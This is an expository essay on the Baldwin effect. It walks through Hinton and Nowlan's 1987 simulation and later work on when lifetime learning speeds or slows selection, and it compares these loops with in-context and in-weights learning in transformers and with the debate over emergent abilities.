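# What evolutionary simulations of the Baldwin effect imply about emergent meta-learning in trained models

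## Two loops of learning, and what would count as a sudden change

Through the Baldwin effect, learning during an animal's life can influence which genes natural selection later favors in its descendants, although nothing the animal learns passes into its own genes. Biologists have argued about the effect since the 1890s, and computer scientists have simulated it since the late 1980s, usually with two nested loops. The outer loop is selection, which acts over generations and changes what parents pass on. The inner loop is learning, which runs within each lifetime and is lost when the learner dies. Language model training has a similar structure. It slowly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to an input, and the trained model can then adapt to examples in a single piece of text while its weights stay the same. Nobody programs in this ability to adapt.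 It appears during training, sometimes quickly after a long period without it, and some researchers have looked to evolution for an explanation. How useful the comparison is depends on which parts of evolution we match to which parts of training, and on what we mean by "sudden".

### The Baldwin effect and its two stages

The American psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed the effect in *A New Factor in Evolution* (1896), where he called it "organic selection". Fossils seemed to show lineages varying in a definite direction, and followers of Lamarck explained the trend by saying that offspring inherit what their parents acquire. Baldwin wanted to explain the same trend by natural selection alone. In one of his illustrations, some creatures that hold objects with thumb and fingers on the same side discover, under pressure of circumstances, how to oppose the thumb. If the new grip is useful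 enough, only the young that are clever or imitative enough to learn it survive. The species then has as long as it needs to accumulate inborn variations until the grip is an instinct.

In *When learning guides evolution* (1987), the biologist John Maynard Smith gave a summary that later authors often quote. If individuals differ genetically in their capacity to learn, the best learners leave the most descendants, and the genes behind that capacity spread. Where the best thing to learn stays the same, this "can lead to the genetic determination of a character" that every earlier generation had to learn.

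The Baldwin effect has two steps, as *Phenotypic plasticity, the Baldwin effect, and the speeding up of evolution* (Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari, 2015) points out, and they need not occur together. I will call them the learning stage and the assimilation stage.

In the learning stage, selection favours plasticity, the capacity of one genotype to produce different traits in response to experience or cues. *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) gives the water flea *Daphnia* as the classic example. Genetically identical fleas grow a protective helmet and tail spine only when they detect a predator's chemical traces.

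In the assimilation stage, a trait that once depended on learning or a cue comes to appear without either. Conrad Waddington coined the term "genetic assimilation". In the 1950s, he exposed fruit-fly pupae to heat, bred only from the flies whose wings then lacked a cross-vein, and eventually produced a line that grew such wings without heat. Santos and colleagues distinguish assimilation from the Baldwin effect because assimilation can work with genetic variation already in the population, whereas Baldwin's original proposal needs new genes. Simulation researchers usually use the term more loosely, for any acquired trait that becomes genetically specified.

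*No Pain, No Gain* (Mayley, 1996) attributes selection's removal of the learning it has just favoured to the cost of learning. A learner performs badly for part of its life, spends energy on practice and on the machinery for it, and may injure itself through mistakes. While only some individuals can learn a valuable new behaviour, the benefit outweighs this cost. Once everybody can learn it, individuals differ mainly in what the learning costs them, and selection favours those born closer to the finished behaviour. If learning has no cost and brings good and poor genotypes to the same final performance, selection has little to act on. This weakening of selection is known as the hiding effect.

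Assimilation is the doubtful stage of the Baldwin effect in nature. Scheiner, Barfield and Holt (2017), in *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XV*, simulated populations facing abrupt or steady environmental change, and found that fixed genetic effects take much longer to replace plasticity than an environment is likely to stay stable. Santos and colleagues saw no clear empirical evidence for the Baldwin effect. Much of the case for it therefore rests on computer models, beginning with Hinton and Nowlan's *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987), in which organisms that learned evolved much faster than those that did not.

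### Learning to learn, and learning from a prompt

In meta-learning, or learning to learn, an outer loop improves how well an inner loop learns. Wang (2020), in *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence*, describes an early experiment with monkeys. Every six trials, the experimenters brought out two new objects and rewarded the monkeys only for choosing a particular one, regardless of its position. The best policy is to guess once, then stay with that object if it was rewarded and switch if it was not. The monkeys learned this policy only after a great many pairs, and could then learn about any new pair from a single trial. Wang sees such nested loops throughout nature, with evolution shaping how an animal learns over its life, and that learning shaping how fast it adapts to a new task. The Baldwin effect is Wang's example at the outermost level.

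Large language models are mostly transformers, a type of neural network, and they learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training proceeds by gradient descent: an algorithm works out how a small change in each weight would alter the prediction error, moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. Then the weights stay put. Suppose a user gives the finished model this prompt:

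> dog: plant, cat: plant, rose: animal, tulip: animal, horse:

A model that continues with "plant" has used the four examples, in which the usual labels are swapped. This is in-context learning (ICL), which means using examples in the prompt to do a task without changing the weights. If the model continues with "animal", it has relied on what it learned about horses in training instead of the examples. This is in-weights learning (IWL), which means storing task information in the weights. With ordinary labels, both give the same answer, so an observer could not tell them apart. Ku and colleagues measure which one a model relies on more by building prompts whose examples conflict with its training.

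The distinction between the two terms is where the information about the particular task comes from. The second term can mislead, because every ability of a trained model is stored in its weights, including the ability to learn from a prompt.

### Two ways to match evolution with training

Genes and lifetimes have no agreed counterparts in machine learning, but Ku and colleagues treat the weights as the genotype and the processing of one prompt as the lifetime. One set of weights produces different outputs for different prompts, much as one water-flea genotype produces different bodies in different ponds.

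*Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues, 2018) instead uses a network's starting weights, together with settings such as the learning rate, as the genotype. A lifetime is a short run of gradient descent from those weights on some task, and fitness depends on performance during or after the run. Offspring inherit the starting weights with small mutations. The program discards the trained weights; passing them on would make the scheme Lamarckian. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which the paper uses for comparison, has the same kind of inner loop but improves the starting weights by gradient descent rather than selection.

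| | Prompt matching | Starting-weights matching |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype | Weights at a given point in training | Weights before work on a task begins |
| Outer loop | Gradient descent over the whole of training | Selection or gradient descent on the starting weights |
| Lifetime | Processing of one prompt | A run of gradient steps on one task |
| Lost at the end of a lifetime | The network's temporary internal activity | Weight changes made for that task |
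| Learning stage | ICL appears | Starting weights become quick to train |
| Assimilation stage | IWL replaces ICL | Starting weights already hold much of the solution |
| Used by | Ku and colleagues; in effect, all research on how ICL arises | Fernando and colleagues; MAML |

A gradient step counts as evolution in one column and as learning in the other, so applying a result from one column to the other requires a separate argument. Most simulations of evolving networks belong in the starting-weights column. Hinton and Nowlan's simulation roughly fits there too, since genes fix some of a network's connections and the network sets the rest by guessing during its lifetime.

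Under the prompt matching, both Baldwin stages are events one can look for in a training run. The learning stage is the point at which a network first begins to benefit from examples in its prompt. The assimilation stage is the later replacement of ICL by IWL, which Ku and colleagues compare with Waddington's flies. Machine-learning researchers call this transience, because a strategy appears during training and is later replaced by another.

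But this order of events is not enough for a Baldwin effect. Baldwin claimed that learning helps the inborn trait evolve, and ICL could appear and then disappear without helping IWL form. It is also unclear what would correspond to Mayley's costs. A transformer performs the same computation on a prompt whether or not it uses the examples in it, and Ku and colleagues suspect that the cost of maintaining ICL may be negligible.

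### Three meanings of "sudden"

Baldwin also thought organic selection might help explain why new forms seem to appear abruptly in fossil deposits. A sweeping change in the environment could spare only individuals near one extreme of the old range of variation, and the next generation would then vary around a new average. But he noted that palaeontologists compare remote periods, never successive generations, so a great deal of change can occur between two samples. An abrupt appearance in the fossils could therefore reflect either a fast change in the population or a gap in the record.

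With trained networks, we need to distinguish three things, and the simplest way is to check which variable is on the graph's horizontal axis.

**A jump over training time.** This kind of jump appears when ability is plotted against progress through one run of the outer loop, measured in training steps or generations. "Abrupt emergence" will mean a rise in ability that follows a long flat period and takes up a small part of the run. The best-known case involves induction heads, components of a transformer's attention mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it will come next. Given A B C A B, for example, they predict C. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the models where researchers first described induction heads, they formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training,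 and in-context learning improved sharply in the same window.

**A jump as data or tasks increase** appears on a graph that plots separate, finished runs against the amount of training data, the size of the model or the task diversity, meaning the number and variety of distinct tasks in the outer loop. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied a one-layer attention network learning to copy the previous token, which is the first half of what an induction head does. With standard softmax attention, the error dropped discontinuously at about 300 training examples. With linear attention, a simplified version, it fell continuously, levelled off, and then declined slowly. Their theory describes which attention pattern a given quantity of data favours, not whether an optimiser reaches it, but ordinary training showed the transition too. Such a curve doesn't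 show how quickly any single network improved during training.

Even when an ability grows smoothly, the way a researcher marks the answers can make the score jump.

### When the score makes the jump

That last possibility became prominent through a dispute about model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the choice of metric was enough to explain the jump in many reported cases.

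Their argument needs only a little arithmetic. Let a model with N parameters have an average error (cross-entropy loss) per token of (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α a negative one, so that the error falls smoothly as N grows. The probability of getting one token right is then

p = exp(−(N/c)^α),

which also changes smoothly. Now mark an answer of L tokens as correct only if every token is right. If errors are independent, accuracy is about p^L, while the expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). Take a five-token answer. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts accuracy from 3% to 8%; raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 lifts accuracy from 33% to 59%. In both cases the model makes half a mistake fewer per answer. Small test sets make the contrast starker, since a model that is right once in a thousand tries will usually score zero on a hundred questions. Errors are not really independent,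 as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the approximation reproduces the shape of the published curves.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric. On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, the GPT-3 family's exact-match accuracy jumped with model size. When the same outputs were scored by the number of token edits needed to correct them, the improvement was smooth, and with more test questions even the small models were more accurate than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and an all-or-nothing multiple-choice grade. The paper also produced a jump by changing the metric. Small transformers that classified handwritten characters from labelled examples improved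 gradually with size, but the improvement looked sudden when a sequence counted as correct only if every character in it was right.

Later work has found jumps that survive a change of metric, a possibility Schaeffer and colleagues had not ruled out. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), scored saved checkpoints on two multiple-choice benchmarks using two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score (a squared error on probabilities). Performance still rose sharply only after the model's general prediction loss had fallen below a threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of the generated text, including word length and vocabulary, shifted together during training.

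Zhao, Qin and colleagues complicate both sides of the dispute in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, repeating the training with hundreds of random seeds (the random numbers behind the initial weights and the order of the data). At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, and the split remained when they scored each sum by the loss on its worst token. As models grew, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, even where the most common outcome jumped from failure to success. A researcher with one run per size might therefore see either a sudden jump or gradual improvement, depending on the seed. There was also a true threshold at three layers of depth, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

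The metric objection is weaker for in-context learning than for arithmetic. A common measure of ICL is the difference between a model's loss at the 500th token of a text and its loss at the 50th. This measure involves no threshold, yet Barez and colleagues report that it too changes abruptly during training. They conclude that metric choice explains some reported jumps but not others, and that it remains open which of the unexplained jumps reflect a real change of mechanism. Behaviour can also jump while a model's internals change gradually. Small networks trained on modular arithmetic can answer their training problems perfectly and new ones only at chance for a long time before they suddenly generalise, yet the circuit responsible for generalising grows steadily throughout that period.

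In simulated evolution, a thresholded score may be the fitness function that determines which individuals reproduce. All-or-nothing credit then changes the course of the search as well as how the curve looks.

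## Hinton and Nowlan's 1987 simulation

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, each organism has a neural network with 20 potential connections, and the network helps it reproduce only if all 20 are right. There are 2^20 (1,048,576) possible networks, and a wrong one gives no clue about the right one, so selection alone can do little more than try networks at random. Hinton and Nowlan admitted that the case was extreme and unrealistic, but they chose it because the arithmetic is easy to follow.

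### One generation, step by step

Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three forms, or alleles. Allele 1 includes the connection, allele 0 leaves it out, and allele ? installs a switch that the organism can set either way during its life. By convention, the right network has every connection present, so 1 is the correct allele, 0 is the wrong one, and ? is the plastic one.

A run has 1,000 organisms and begins with random alleles, on average 25% correct, 25% wrong and 50% plastic. The program then repeats three steps:

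1. **Learning.** Each organism gets up to 1,000 guesses. A guess sets all its switches at random, regardless of earlier guesses. If a guess completes the right network, the organism keeps those settings and stops. An organism with even one wrong allele can never succeed.
2. **Scoring.** An organism that succeeds on guess g has fitness F = 1 + 19(1 − g/1000). One born with all 20 correct alleles needs no guesses (g = 0) and scores 20. One that never succeeds scores 1.
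3. **Mating.** For each of the 1,000 offspring, the program draws two parents with probability proportional to fitness. In the version that Santos and colleagues describe, it picks a random point along the chromosome and copies the genes before that point from one parent and the rest from the other. There is no mutation. A plastic allele stays plastic in the offspring, whatever setting the parent found for it.

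### What a plastic allele is worth

An organism in the first generation has no wrong allele with probability 0.75^20, or about 0.003. Roughly three of the 1,000 therefore have any chance of learning the network, and the others guess in vain. If a genotype has Q plastic alleles and no wrong ones, a single guess succeeds with probability 2^−Q, so the chance of success within 1,000 guesses is

1 − (1 − 2^−Q)^1000.

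Each guess lowers fitness by 0.019, so expected fitness depends on the average number of guesses an organism uses. Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, derived this average, which is the chance above multiplied by 2^Q. Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, calculated the fitness values below for genotypes with no wrong alleles.

| Plastic alleles (Q) | Chance of success | Average guesses used | Expected fitness | Gain from turning one ? into a 1 |
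|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 20.0 | – |
| 1 | almost 1 | 2 | 19.96 | 0.2% |
| 5 | almost 1 | 32 | 19.4 | 1.6% |
| 8 | 0.98 | 251 | 15.2 | 15% |
| 10 | 0.62 | 639 | 7.9 | 48% |
| 12 | 0.22 | 887 | 3.1 | 58% |
| 15 | 0.03 | 985 | 1.3 | 22% |
| 20 | 0.001 | almost 1,000 | 1.01 | 0.9% |

The last column shows how strongly selection favours assimilation. This pressure weakens as the number of plastic alleles falls, which is the hiding effect. For an organism with ten plastic alleles, replacing one with a correct allele raises expected fitness by almost half. With five plastic alleles, expected fitness is already 19.4, compared with 20 for an organism born with every allele correct. Replacing the last plastic allele raises it by only 0.2%.

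Plasticity alone is not much use, since an organism with 20 plastic switches has about one chance in a thousand of finding the correct network. But fitness rises steeply as correct alleles replace plastic ones, taking the number of plastic alleles from 15 down to 5. Without plastic alleles, the fitness landscape would be flat except for a single spike. Hinton and Nowlan compared the difference to searching for a needle in a haystack when somebody tells you that you are getting close.

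### From a few learners to a whole population

The first generation may contain no successful learner. Harvey calculated an average of 0.56 successful learners in a population of 1,000, which leaves a 57% chance of none. Belew estimated about two and reported that simulations agreed. Only Harvey's estimate follows from the starting allele frequencies. Belew's formula used ten plastic alleles, the average over the whole population, but genotypes with no wrong alleles average about 13 plastic alleles out of 20, so most of them fail to learn.

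A successful learner also has to pass on its luck, although almost every available partner carries wrong alleles. With the crossover described above and a random partner from the first generation, an offspring escapes wrong alleles with probability

(0.75 + 0.75² + … + 0.75^19)/19 ≈ 0.16.

In a population where nearly everybody has a fitness of 1, a parent with a fitness of 8 has about 16 offspring on average. Two or three of those will have no wrong allele, though some may have too many switches to succeed. Hinton and Nowlan estimated that a good genotype produces, on average, more than one good offspring with learning and fewer than one without it. Santos and colleagues later showed that a good genotype can also spread without learning.

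Once learners are established, their numbers grow rapidly. If their average fitness is 10 and everyone else's is 1, learners supply 9% of the parents when they make up 1% of the population, and 53% when they make up 10%. Wrong alleles disappear just as fast, because their carriers hardly reproduce.

Belew describes a quiet period in which a few learners appear each generation and the allele frequencies barely move. Then two learners mate and have offspring that can also learn, an event Belew calls "ignition", and the population changes within a few generations. Correct alleles first replace wrong ones, then begin to replace plastic ones. In Harvey's runs, the takeoff typically came between generations 5 and 15.

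The takeoff is a case of abrupt emergence, and it stays abrupt even when the reward is much smaller. When Harvey reduced the fitness range from 1–20 to 1–2, the takeoff was delayed until perhaps generation 50 but was about as sharp, because a favoured type still multiplies exponentially.

When the takeoff begins is largely a matter of chance. Belew ran the simulation five times with different random numbers, and the runs differed mainly in when the takeoff began, so an average over them rises more gradually than any single run. A population that started with 31% wrong alleles took much longer to take off, because fewer than one organism in 1,000 begins with no wrong allele (0.69^20 ≈ 0.0006). Smaller populations went through the whole sequence faster than larger ones, since the offspring of one very fit parent make up a larger share of a small population.

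Hinton and Nowlan published allele frequencies for 50 generations of a typical run. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, reports that the wrong alleles were gone after about 20 generations, leaving roughly 45% of the genes plastic and 55% correct, with no apparent change after that. An average organism would then have nine plastic alleles and eleven correct ones, for which Turney, in *How to Shift Bias*, calculates a fitness of about 11.6.

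Without learning, Hinton and Nowlan's program never found the correct network. Turney notes that this is unsurprising, because 50 generations of 1,000 organisms test at most 50,000 of the roughly one million possibilities. But the runs with and without learning are compared by number of organisms, and each learner makes many guesses. In a single generation, 1,000 learners can make up to a million guesses in total, nearly the number of possible networks. Hinton and Nowlan were open about this. They claimed that one learning trial can help the evolutionary search almost as much as producing a new organism, while taking far less time and energy. The advantage of learning therefore depends on that saving in time and energy.

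### Why plastic alleles persist

The plastic alleles should eventually disappear, since an organism that doesn't need to guess is always at least slightly fitter. Hinton and Nowlan attributed the survival of these alleles to the weak selection visible in the top rows of the table. About 30% of alleles were still plastic in a run of 500 generations. Belew agreed with Hinton and Nowlan's explanation and thought the share was approaching zero extremely slowly.

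Harvey showed that plastic alleles generally never disappear from the population completely. In 20 runs of 500 generations, their final share ranged from 6% to 20%. In 19 of those runs, at least one gene had become plastic in every member of the population. The correct allele for that connection was lost, and without mutation it could not return, however long the run continued.

Genetic drift and hitch-hiking produce this result. Drift is the random change in allele frequencies that happens because each generation is a finite sample of the last. If two alleles are equally good, one will eventually take over by chance. Hitch-hiking begins when the first successful learner appears. Its fitness is so much higher than its neighbours' that within ten generations at least half of the gene pool typically descends from it, so its plastic alleles spread along with its correct ones. Weighting Harvey's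 formula by the chance of success gives about 11 plastic alleles in an average first-generation learner.

Harvey's mathematics suggests that drift alone would not be enough to explain why plastic alleles persist. If s is the proportional advantage of the correct allele at one gene and N is the population size, selection should usually beat drift when 2sN is well above 1. It is 3.8 for the last plastic allele and about 15 for an organism with four plastic alleles. Yet one of Harvey's populations ended with four genes fixed as plastic. Harvey attributes this to hitch-hiking, which can make the correct allele rare at some genes before the slower competition between learned and inborn connections begins. Which connections stay learned therefore depends partly on which alleles the first successful organism happened to carry.

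Turney attributes the remaining plastic alleles to mutation. Harvey's explanation does not depend on mutation, which would in fact allow a lost correct allele to return.

No one has explained why the original curves flatten out at 45%. Harvey's own runs did not come close to that level, and Harvey suggested that a quirk of the program or a loosely hand-drawn graph might be the cause. The shape of the curves is safer to rely on than the level at which they plateau.

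These curves are also weak evidence for assimilation. If a typical first learner has 11 plastic alleles and the published population settles at nine, selection has made only about two more connections innate. *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (Fontanari and Santos, 2017) argues that such curves show only that selection favours learning, and that demonstrating the Baldwin effect requires the plastic alleles to disappear. In the run it plots, every individual had the plastic allele at one gene from generation 91, which ruled out a fully innate network. The paper also counts how often all 20 connections become innate, but that result belongs with the later work on when learning speeds up selection.

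### Better learners keep more of their plasticity

Random guessing is about the poorest form of learning, and Hinton and Nowlan argued that a more sophisticated method would only strengthen their case. Belew's extension shows that this holds for the learning stage but not for assimilation.

Belew gave the offspring of successful learners a "cultural advantage", a 0.6 probability of setting each switch correctly instead of 0.5, as if their parents had given them a hint. The population found the network sooner. But it reached about 80% plastic alleles and 20% correct ones before the plastic share began to decline slowly, and its fitness levelled off lower than without the hints.

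The formula for expected fitness shows why. For a genotype with ten plastic alleles, the hint raises the chance of success on each guess from about 0.001 to 0.006, and expected fitness from 7.9 to 16.9. Replacing one of those plastic alleles with a correct one then raises expected fitness by only 7%, compared with 48% without the hint. Better learning thus extends the hiding effect to genotypes with many more plastic alleles. When Belew added a low rate of mutation, the population converged faster still and reached as high a fitness as without hints.

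Belew also tried giving the hint to random members of the next generation instead of the learner's own offspring. With two recipients, this worked worse than passing the hint to offspring, because most strangers had a wrong allele and could not use it. Random sharing did better than passing it to offspring when the number of recipients was raised to 16.

Houghton replaced learning with cooperation and got a similar pattern. Organisms had only correct and wrong alleles, and the program repeatedly put them into random groups of four. A group succeeded if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member had the correct allele. The average number of correct alleles rose quickly to 16 and then much more slowly. At 16, a random group already succeeds 97% of the time, so there is little reward for completing the set. The 1987 result therefore requires some way for incomplete genotypes to be rewarded,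 and learning is only one way to do that. Rewarding incomplete genotypes also causes the slowdown near the end, because it reduces the advantage of having a complete one.

### The limits Hinton and Nowlan set

Hinton and Nowlan's main reservation was that learning helps only if the landscape would be hard to search without it. They wrote that a biologist who thinks natural landscapes already have gentle slopes will find the Baldwin effect "of little interest", but they did not claim to know which kind of landscape is typical. Evolution evidently works, so the landscapes it searches must have some structure, but adaptive processes within organisms may have supplied part of it.

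The learner must also recognise success. In the simulation, an organism stops guessing when its network is right. Without that ability, it would lose the good settings on the next guess. Hinton and Nowlan accepted that this ability has to exist before the Baldwin effect can begin. Selection changes how many connections are left to learning, but the guessing procedure and the test for success are there from the start, so the model does not explain where the inner loop comes from. Belew thought it close to absurd for an organism to know when its own neural wiring is correct, but reasonable for an animal to tell when it had found something good.

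Another simplification is that genes and learning operate on the same 20 connections. Hinton and Nowlan said that their argument did not depend on this, and that a gene could influence many connections at once. Lamarckian inheritance would then be very hard to compute, because an organism would have to work backwards from what it had learned to the genetic changes that would produce it. The Baldwin effect avoids that calculation because selection depends only on how well the organisms do. Belew pointed out a more serious difference from real networks, where most learning algorithms can reduce an existing connection to zero but cannot create one that the genes left out.

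Finally, the argument applies to predictable features of the environment. Hinton and Nowlan distinguished it from the more familiar argument for learning, that some things change too fast or too irregularly for genes to specify. In their simulation the right network never changes, so a connection that became innate would stay useful.

Belew tested a changing target by altering several of the required connections every 25 generations. The original population, with neither mutation nor cultural advantage, could not follow the changes. The population with cultural advantage coped with the change at generation 25 because the connections involved were still plastic, but it failed at generation 50 because one of the altered connections had already become innate. Plastic alleles that remain at generation 24 can therefore help the population survive the change at generation 25, even though they look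 like unfinished assimilation. Mutation alone let a population recover slowly, and mutation combined with cultural advantage worked best. Later simulations, which evolve starting weights for many tasks, also have targets that vary.

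## When lifetime learning speeds selection and when it slows it

Hinton and Nowlan concluded that learning makes evolution much faster. Two later studies that shared some authors tested this and reached nearly opposite conclusions, largely because they assumed different things about the genes of organisms that cannot learn.

### Two verdicts on one simulation

Santos and colleagues took learning out of the simulation and gave each gene only two alleles, correct and wrong, equally common at the start. Maynard Smith had predicted that such a population of 1,000 would produce a perfect organism about once in 1,000 generations, and that mating would then break up its genes. The predicted frequency is right, but perfect organisms spread despite mating. If a perfect organism supplies the genes before the crossover point and a random partner supplies the rest, the offspring is perfect with an average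 probability of (1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2^19)/19, or about 1/19. A perfect organism has 20 times the fitness of the others, so it has about 20 offspring as the first parent, and slightly more than one of them is perfect. About one more perfect offspring comes from matings in which it is the second parent, so perfect organisms roughly double in number each generation.

Of the simulated populations of 1,000 individuals, 17% became uniformly perfect, after an average of 174 generations. In the rest, drift eliminated the correct allele of at least one gene before that could happen. Populations of 100,000 needed only 28 generations on average, about as many as Hinton and Nowlan's learners took.

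Santos and colleagues still found that learning can speed up evolution, but only if the number of guesses is close to 2^(L/2), where L is the number of genes, and the population is smaller than about a tenth of the 2^L possible networks. The 1987 settings meet both conditions, but even there Santos and colleagues estimated that one extra genotype is worth ten guesses, whereas Hinton and Nowlan had valued a guess almost as highly as a new organism. With 30 genes and only 1,000 guesses, even an arbitrarily large population of learners would need more than 1,000 generations.

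Fontanari and Santos returned to Hinton and Nowlan's starting frequencies, with only a quarter of the alleles correct. If organisms can't learn, a plastic allele is as useless as a wrong one. The chance that a first-generation organism has the correct genotype is 0.25^20, about one in a trillion, compared with one in a million in the 2015 study. Fontanari and Santos ran each setting between 10^5 and 10^8 times. Each run ended when every organism had the correct genotype, or when a wrong or plastic allele replaced all others at some gene and made that impossible.

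With 1,000 guesses, the correct genotype took over in 16.7% of runs. Fontanari and Santos estimated the probability without learning at about 10^−7, extrapolating from runs that started with more correct alleles. By this comparison, learning improves the odds more than a millionfold. But the non-learners of 2015 did as well as the learners of 2017. The benefit of learning therefore depends on whether the comparison population has a mixture of correct and wrong alleles in place of the plastic ones, or alleles that do nothing. When plastic alleles were rare at the start and nearly half the alleles were correct, learning lowered the chance that the correct genotype would take over.

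The successful learners needed 2,026 generations on average, so Hinton and Nowlan's 50-generation run was far too short to show complete assimilation.

The number of guesses matters too, and the best number was about 2^(0.4L) for L genes. That is roughly 256 for 20 genes, a quarter of what Hinton and Nowlan allowed. With fewer guesses, fewer organisms succeed. A genotype with ten plastic alleles and no wrong ones has a 22% chance of success with 250 guesses and a 62% chance with 1,000. With more guesses, each guess used lowers fitness by less, so selection for replacing learned connections with inborn ones is weaker. Replacing the last plastic allele raises expected fitness by about 0.8% with 250 guesses, but by only 0.2% with 1,000.

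Selection does not find this best number by itself. Fontanari and Santos let organisms inherit their limits on guessing, which started at random values between 1 and 2,000. The populations that became perfect tended to end up with high limits. If two organisms succeed on the same guess, the fitness formula gives a higher score to the one with the higher limit. Each organism therefore benefits from a high limit, even though high limits make a perfect population less likely.

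### How learning hides genetic differences

Learning that is effective and carries little fitness penalty slows assimilation through what Mayley named the hiding effect in 1997. In 1996, Mayley had isolated the effect of the penalty with a simpler task. Each of 100 organisms had 20 bits, and its score was the number of ones. A learner could flip one bit of its phenotype (the finished organism, as distinct from its genes) if that raised the score. The population began clustered around one random genotype, as if the environment had just changed, and evolved by mutation for 100 generations.

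When learning carried no penalty, the population soon reached nearly perfect scores, but only about 15% of organisms were born with all 20 ones. The others had to learn the last bit. Mayley calculated that mutation alone would produce about 18%, so selection was not helping to make that bit innate. When learning carried a half-point penalty, 90% of organisms were born perfect, and the rest were new mutants.

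In both cases the average score reached its maximum sooner than without learning. Mayley took this as a sign that learning was guiding evolution, but an earlier maximum is weak evidence of faster genetic change. The program selected parents by rank. With the half-point penalty, every imperfect organism gained the same half point from learning, so learning did not change the ranking. The score could have risen sooner simply because learning supplied part of it.

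Assimilation also requires what Mayley calls neighbourhood correlation, which means that organisms with similar phenotypes also have similar genotypes. Mayley tested this with a scrambled version of the task, in which the phenotype was a copy of the genotype if the genotype had an even number of ones and had every bit reversed otherwise. An organism that could reach the perfect phenotype by learning one bit was then 19 mutations away from being born with it. Learning still improved each organism's score by one, but it could not guide the population to the optimum.

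Downing (2009), in *Computational Explorations of the Baldwin Effect*, sees this requirement as a serious obstacle for brains. The human brain has about 10^14 synapses, but the human genome has only tens of thousands of genes, so a learned change to particular synapses has no obvious genetic counterpart. Downing suggests that genes could assimilate a general aptitude. A child might inherit a good memory for sequences, but not a parent's chess openings.

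Keesing and Stork, in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, found the hiding effect in networks that learned by adjusting their weights. Their 200 networks had to recognise the first five letters of the alphabet on a 9 × 9 grid of pixels. Genes determined the starting weights, and a simple error-correcting rule then trained each network. Fitness was the number of letters a network classified correctly after training, but offspring inherited only the starting weights, altered by mutation and crossover. Keesing and Stork measured genetic progress by testing the networks before training.

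After 100 generations, an intermediate amount of training had produced much better newborn networks than no training. But with 500 training examples per network, every network learned all five letters, and evolution was slowest.

Keesing and Stork explain this with two hypothetical networks. At birth, network A recognises one letter and network B recognises two, so selection without learning favours B. But A's weights lie closer to a good solution, so a little training brings A up to four letters and leaves B at two. Selection then favours A. With enough training, both networks recognise all five letters, and A's better genes no longer give it an advantage.

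Newborn networks improved faster over the generations when the amount of training varied. In one version, every network received 20 examples. In another, each received a random number between 0 and 40, also averaging 20. Some networks in that version received very little training, and those with good starting weights could still do well. Keesing and Stork report that evolution with uniform training performed twice as well as evolution alone, and evolution with varied training four times as well. In a typical generation, training raised fitness by only about 5%, so most of a network's ability came from selection among its trained ancestors.

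### The general condition

Paenke, Sendhoff and Kawecki (2007), in *Influence of plasticity and learning on evolution under directional selection*, proposed a general condition for when plasticity speeds evolution and when it slows it. Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff (2009), in *The Influence of Learning on Evolution*, then proved a version for finite populations. Let f(x) be the fitness of genotype x without learning, and f_L(x) its fitness with learning. The gain from learning is

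g(x) = f_L(x) / f(x).

Learning speeds up evolution if the gain from learning is larger for genotypes that are already fitter. It slows evolution if the gain is larger for less fit genotypes, and doesn't affect its speed if the gain is the same for all.

An asexual population without mutation might contain a weak genotype W with fitness 2 and a strong genotype S with fitness 3. Without learning, the ratio of S to W grows by a factor of 3/2 each generation. With learning, it grows by f_L(S)/f_L(W), which equals 3/2 × g(S)/g(W). S therefore spreads faster with learning only if g(S) is larger than g(W). The last column below gives the number of generations S needs to grow from 1% to 99% of the population, which is ln(9,801) divided by the logarithm of the growth factor.

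| Effect of learning | Fitness of W | Fitness of S | Gain of W | Gain of S | Generations from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 2 | 3 | – | – | 23 |
| Adds 2 to both | 4 | 5 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 41 |
| Adds 2 to W and 2.5 to S | 4 | 5.5 | 2.00 | 1.83 | 29 |
| Doubles both | 4 | 6 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 23 |
| Adds 1 to W and 3 to S | 3 | 6 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 13 |
| Brings both to 10 | 10 | 10 | 5.00 | 3.33 | No selection |

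Giving both genotypes the same bonus slows evolution because the bonus is proportionally larger for the weak one, as Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff point out in *On the Influence of Lifetime Learning on Selection Pressure*. The third row shows that even a somewhat larger bonus for the strong genotype can slow evolution. The last row shows the pure hiding effect.

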